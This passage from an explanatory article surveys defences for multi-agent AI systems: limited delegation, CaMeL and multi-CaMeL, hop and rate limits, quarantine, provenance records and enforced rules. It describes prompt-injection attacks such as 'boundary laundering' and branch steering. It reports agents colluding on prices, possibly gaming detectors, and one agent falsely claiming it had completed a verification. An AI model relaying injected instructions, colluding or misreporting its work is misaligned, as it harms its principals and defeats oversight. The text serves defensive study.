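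The strictest rule is that a delegated task may use only permissions that every agent in the chain has, so adding another agent can't add permissions. This rule would have prevented the confused deputy problem in Hardy's compiler, but it would also stop an office assistant that can't make payments itself from delegating them to the payment agent.

A more practical version lets the principal issue a limited grant. The finance manager might authorise payments of up to $2,000 to accounts already on the supplier list. The assistant can pass on this grant, or a narrower one, but can't extend it. If the outsider's email leads the assistant to request the use of a new account number, the payment agent's software refuses because no grant covers it, however convincing the message is. As the carrier, the assistant can still pass on the outsider's request, but it can't pass on the authority to fulfil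 it.

The drawback is that somebody has to foresee what the agents will need. When a supplier really changes banks, the finance manager has to approve the change, and a manager who gets too many such requests may stop reading them.

The attack on Google's repository depended on a public agent holding a project member's token, which suggests that limits on delegation matter. But this is only one case, and it doesn't measure how much such limits reduce risk. They also don't prevent the misuse of permissions an agent needs. In Microsoft's relay case, the agent that leaked medical details was allowed to read them and to send messages, so preventing the leak would have required another rule on who could receive the details.

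### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

CaMeL, a design for single agents, prevents untrusted text from adding actions to an agent's plan. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, it divides the work between two models and a program:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan. The plan is a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order.
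2. A second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and extracts or summarises information from it. This model has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before each tool call.

An instruction hidden in an email may corrupt a summary, but it can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email.

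This protection doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with three agents that all used CaMeL. A user asked a lead agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the data, which contained a hidden instruction, and a notification agent sent the summary. The hidden instruction didn't affect the plans of the lead agent or the database agent. But the lead agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a request from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

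Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents if a tool returns untrusted text and agents can use the result of one tool call in the next. If the agent that uses the tool has a subordinate, it can write the text into the subordinate's instructions. If it has a superior, it can return the text to the superior, which can then include it in a second request to the same agent.

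Multi-CaMeL splits each message into an instruction and a set of attached values. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but not the contents of the values, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This protects the target without anyone having to identify the originator.

They tested the design on 949 attacked tasks per model. The table shows the attack success rates.

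| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks. Multi-CaMeL stopped the rest, about nine out of 4,745 (0.2%), all of which used boundary laundering. That percentage may understate the importance of this gap, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the gap would target it. GPT-5.5's score without CaMeL doesn't show that the model is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every frontier model in a large competition.

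On 112 harmless tasks in industrial maintenance and management, CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The additional loss from multi-CaMeL is small enough that it could be due to chance for any one model.

Most of the failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a subordinate agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a different one, and the lead agent continued without adjusting its plan.

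Multi-CaMeL might not have protected the company with the changed bank details. If the office assistant's plan already included a step for forwarding suppliers' new details, the outsider's email could trigger that step without adding anything to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their guarantee does not rule it out. A security rule against saving account numbers that come from emails would help, but they ran their tests without any such rules.

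The guarantee also covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one superior, not discussions among equals or agents that share files. The current interpreter can miss some indirect ways a value depends on untrusted text.

### Teaching models to doubt their peers

Developers can also try to make the target itself more resistant. Microsoft Research recommends training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and to refuse instructions that conflict with their principal's intent.

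The results without CaMeL give some indirect evidence that models can get better at resisting attacks. Of the attacks tested, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against the newer GPT-5.5. Training against prompt injection may explain part of that difference, though the test doesn't isolate its effect. A low success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may have failed to carry out some attacks for the same reason.

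Anthropic argues that an agent made more suspicious by this kind of training may also reject a true report that only one colleague can make. Microsoft Research further suggests that agents should require a stated reason before they act. In its relay case, however, the attacker supplied a plausible reason, so an agent would also have to check whether the reason was true.

Caution can also spread without training. On Microsoft's live platform, one agent had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, but it gradually began to warn others about suspicious content. The researchers' attacks also started a discussion that one agent turned into the privacy manifesto that became a top post. New agents then adopted the manifesto's norms before facing any attacks themselves.

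This observation hasn't been tested as a defence. Only a few agents developed such habits, and Microsoft Research doesn't compare the platform with an identical one without the manifesto. Some agents might have become more cautious anyway as they saw more attacks. A test could send the same attacks to two copies of the platform, one with the manifesto and one without.

Nobody controls which norms spread among the agents, either. In the smear campaign, the other agents outvoted an agent that objected. An attacker could presumably write a popular manifesto too.

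### Limiting how far a message spreads

If some agents will always comply with malicious messages, a developer can still limit how many other agents they reach. OWASP lists the risk of a single fault spreading from agent to agent as ASI08. Microsoft Research proposes limiting hops and message rates and quarantining suspected outbreaks, but hasn't published tests of these measures.

If each agent that complies forwards a malicious message to b others, and each of them complies with probability p, it recruits b × p more on average. As in the earlier example with 30% compliance, spread dies out on average when this number is below 1. Including the first agent, the expected number that comply within h hops is

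1 + bp + (bp)² + … + (bp)^h.

With b = 3 and p = 0.5, bp is 1.5. Three hops then reach

1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 ≈ 8 agents,

while ten hops would reach about 171. With p = 0.3, bp is only 0.9, and the sum with no limit on hops is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. In this example, a limit of three hops achieves about as much as training that lowers compliance from 50% to 30%.

The calculation assumes that agents comply independently and that no agent gets the message twice. Copies of one model are unlikely to comply independently. Microsoft's worm, with b and p both equal to 1, violated the second assumption when it returned to the first agent. When agents get the message more than once, the formula overstates how many different agents comply, but each repetition still costs the principals money.

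To enforce a hop limit, the platform's software must increase a counter each time one message leads to another, even if the agent writes a new message instead of forwarding the old one. Otherwise, a relay would reset the counter. A hop limit can also block legitimate work that needs several hops. In the car repair example, the request takes three hops to reach the parts supplier, so a limit of two would stop the repair. The same limit might not stop a relay like Microsoft's, which needed only one intermediary.

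Rate limits have to cover the channel an attack uses. Microsoft's platform imposed a 30-minute delay between posts, but the worm travelled by direct message. A limit that only delays messages gives people time to step in, while one that allows each agent a single new recipient also lowers b. In the example with p = 0.5, this second limit reduces bp from 1.5 to 0.5 and the expected total to 2, even without a hop limit.

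Quarantine blocks a suspected carrier's outgoing messages. If it catches a share q of complying agents before they forward anything, each complying agent recruits bp × (1 − q) others on average. With bp = 1.5, quarantine has to catch more than a third of them for the spread to die out. If it catches half, the expected total is four complying agents, including the first. But quarantine depends on a filter or sequence monitor to flag carriers, and every false alarm blocks an honest agent's messages. An attacker might also use a smear campaign to get an honest agent quarantined.

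### Tracing a message back to its origin

Provenance records help to find the originator after something has gone wrong. For every message, the system stores the sender, the recipient, the time and references to the earlier texts that the sender relied on. With such records, an investigator could trace the change of bank details backwards:

1. The supplier list contains a new account number. The record of the change names the payment agent and refers to the office assistant's confirmation.
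2. The confirmation refers to the email that the assistant checked.
3. The payment agent had asked for confirmation because of an earlier request from the assistant. That request refers to the same email.
4. The email came from outside the company and refers to nothing earlier. The investigator compares its sender's address with the one the company has on file, then phones the supplier.

The trace leads to the originator, although perhaps only to an address and not a person. To prevent the loss, software could also follow these references before the payment agent saves anything and reject a confirmation that has the same source as the request.

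The system has to write these records, because agents' own accounts can be false. During Microsoft's fake audit, one agent reported that it had completed a verification, but the system logs didn't support this.

A complete log may still leave the cause unclear. If an agent reads twenty emails and then writes a message, the log can show that all twenty were in its input, but not which of them influenced the message. CaMeL can be more precise because its interpreter tracks individual values. The tradeoff is that its plans are rigid.

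Records also take up storage and contain private information. Tracing Microsoft's relay would require a log of the whole platform. In an open network, the trace may stop at the company's boundary unless the next company cooperates.

### Rules with penalties, and who enforces them

Some failures involve no bad message to block or trace. For example, sellers' agents may need only public listings to copy each other's prices and keep them high. For such cases, Bisconti and colleagues propose Institutional AI, which makes rules and their enforcement part of the system the agents work in. In their outline, agents propose changes to the rules and rate each other's compliance. Different agents make the rules, interpret them and carry out tasks, so that none controls everything.

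*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version in a simulated market. Two agents ran competing firms, and each decided how much of two products to make. Prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't exchange messages, but they could see the market's history and collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to its rival.

With 90 runs per condition, severe collusion appeared in 50.0% of runs without rules, in 44.4% when the agents' instructions prohibited collusion, and in 5.6% when a system of warnings, fines and suspensions enforced the rules. With GPT-5 Mini, there was more collusion under the written prohibition alone than with no rules.

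The enforcement system uses a "governance graph". A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), describes this graph as a public structure outside the agents that logs every enforcement event. In the market, it defined states such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and what would move a firm from one to another. The fines were meant to make collusion unprofitable, which requires

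probability of a penalty × expected penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion.

If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 per round and is penalized half the time, the penalty must average at least $600 to offset the gain.

The drop to 5.6% is large, but the researchers scored collusion with the same measures the detector used, market concentration and specialisation. A firm could therefore lower its score by staying just under the detector's limits, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game them. The agents also still broke the rules often, with 427 fines and at least one penalty or warning in 81 of the 90 runs.

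A language model that oversees other agents may have the same faults as they do. Bisconti and colleagues concede that supervisory models can inherit the agents' biases, and that several supervisors may fail together if they align with each other's judgments. They recommend varied sources of information, several independent ways of observing the agents, and separate powers for different supervisors. Using different models may help only partly, since even models from different developers often make the same errors.

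The market test avoids this objection because its detector was ordinary software with fixed limits. Such limits work for quantities and market shares, but they cannot determine whether a friendly questionnaire serves an attacker. A model or a person would have to judge that, and if a model did, the objection would apply again.

The table matches each safeguard to the failure it addresses.

| Safeguard | Role it acts on | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves open |
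|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and verified identity | Originator | Forged or altered messages | A genuine sender that someone has manipulated |
| Limited delegation | Carrier | A request that borrows another agent's powers | Misuse of powers the agent needs |
| Separating untrusted text from actions | Target | Hidden instructions that add actions | False data, and harmful steps already in the plan |
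| Training to doubt peers | Target | Obedience to requests without authority | Plausible requests, and true reports the agent rejects |
| Protective norms (observed, not tested) | Target | Attacks that agents have already discussed | New attacks and harmful norms |
| Hop and rate limits | Carrier | Worms and overloaded systems | Short relays |
| Quarantine | Carrier | Outbreaks that a monitor detects | Undetected carriers, and honest agents it cuts off |
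| Provenance records | Originator | Attacks with a hidden source | Sources outside the records |
| Rules with automatic penalties | Any agent | Measurable harm without an attacker, such as collusion | Harm that software can't measure |
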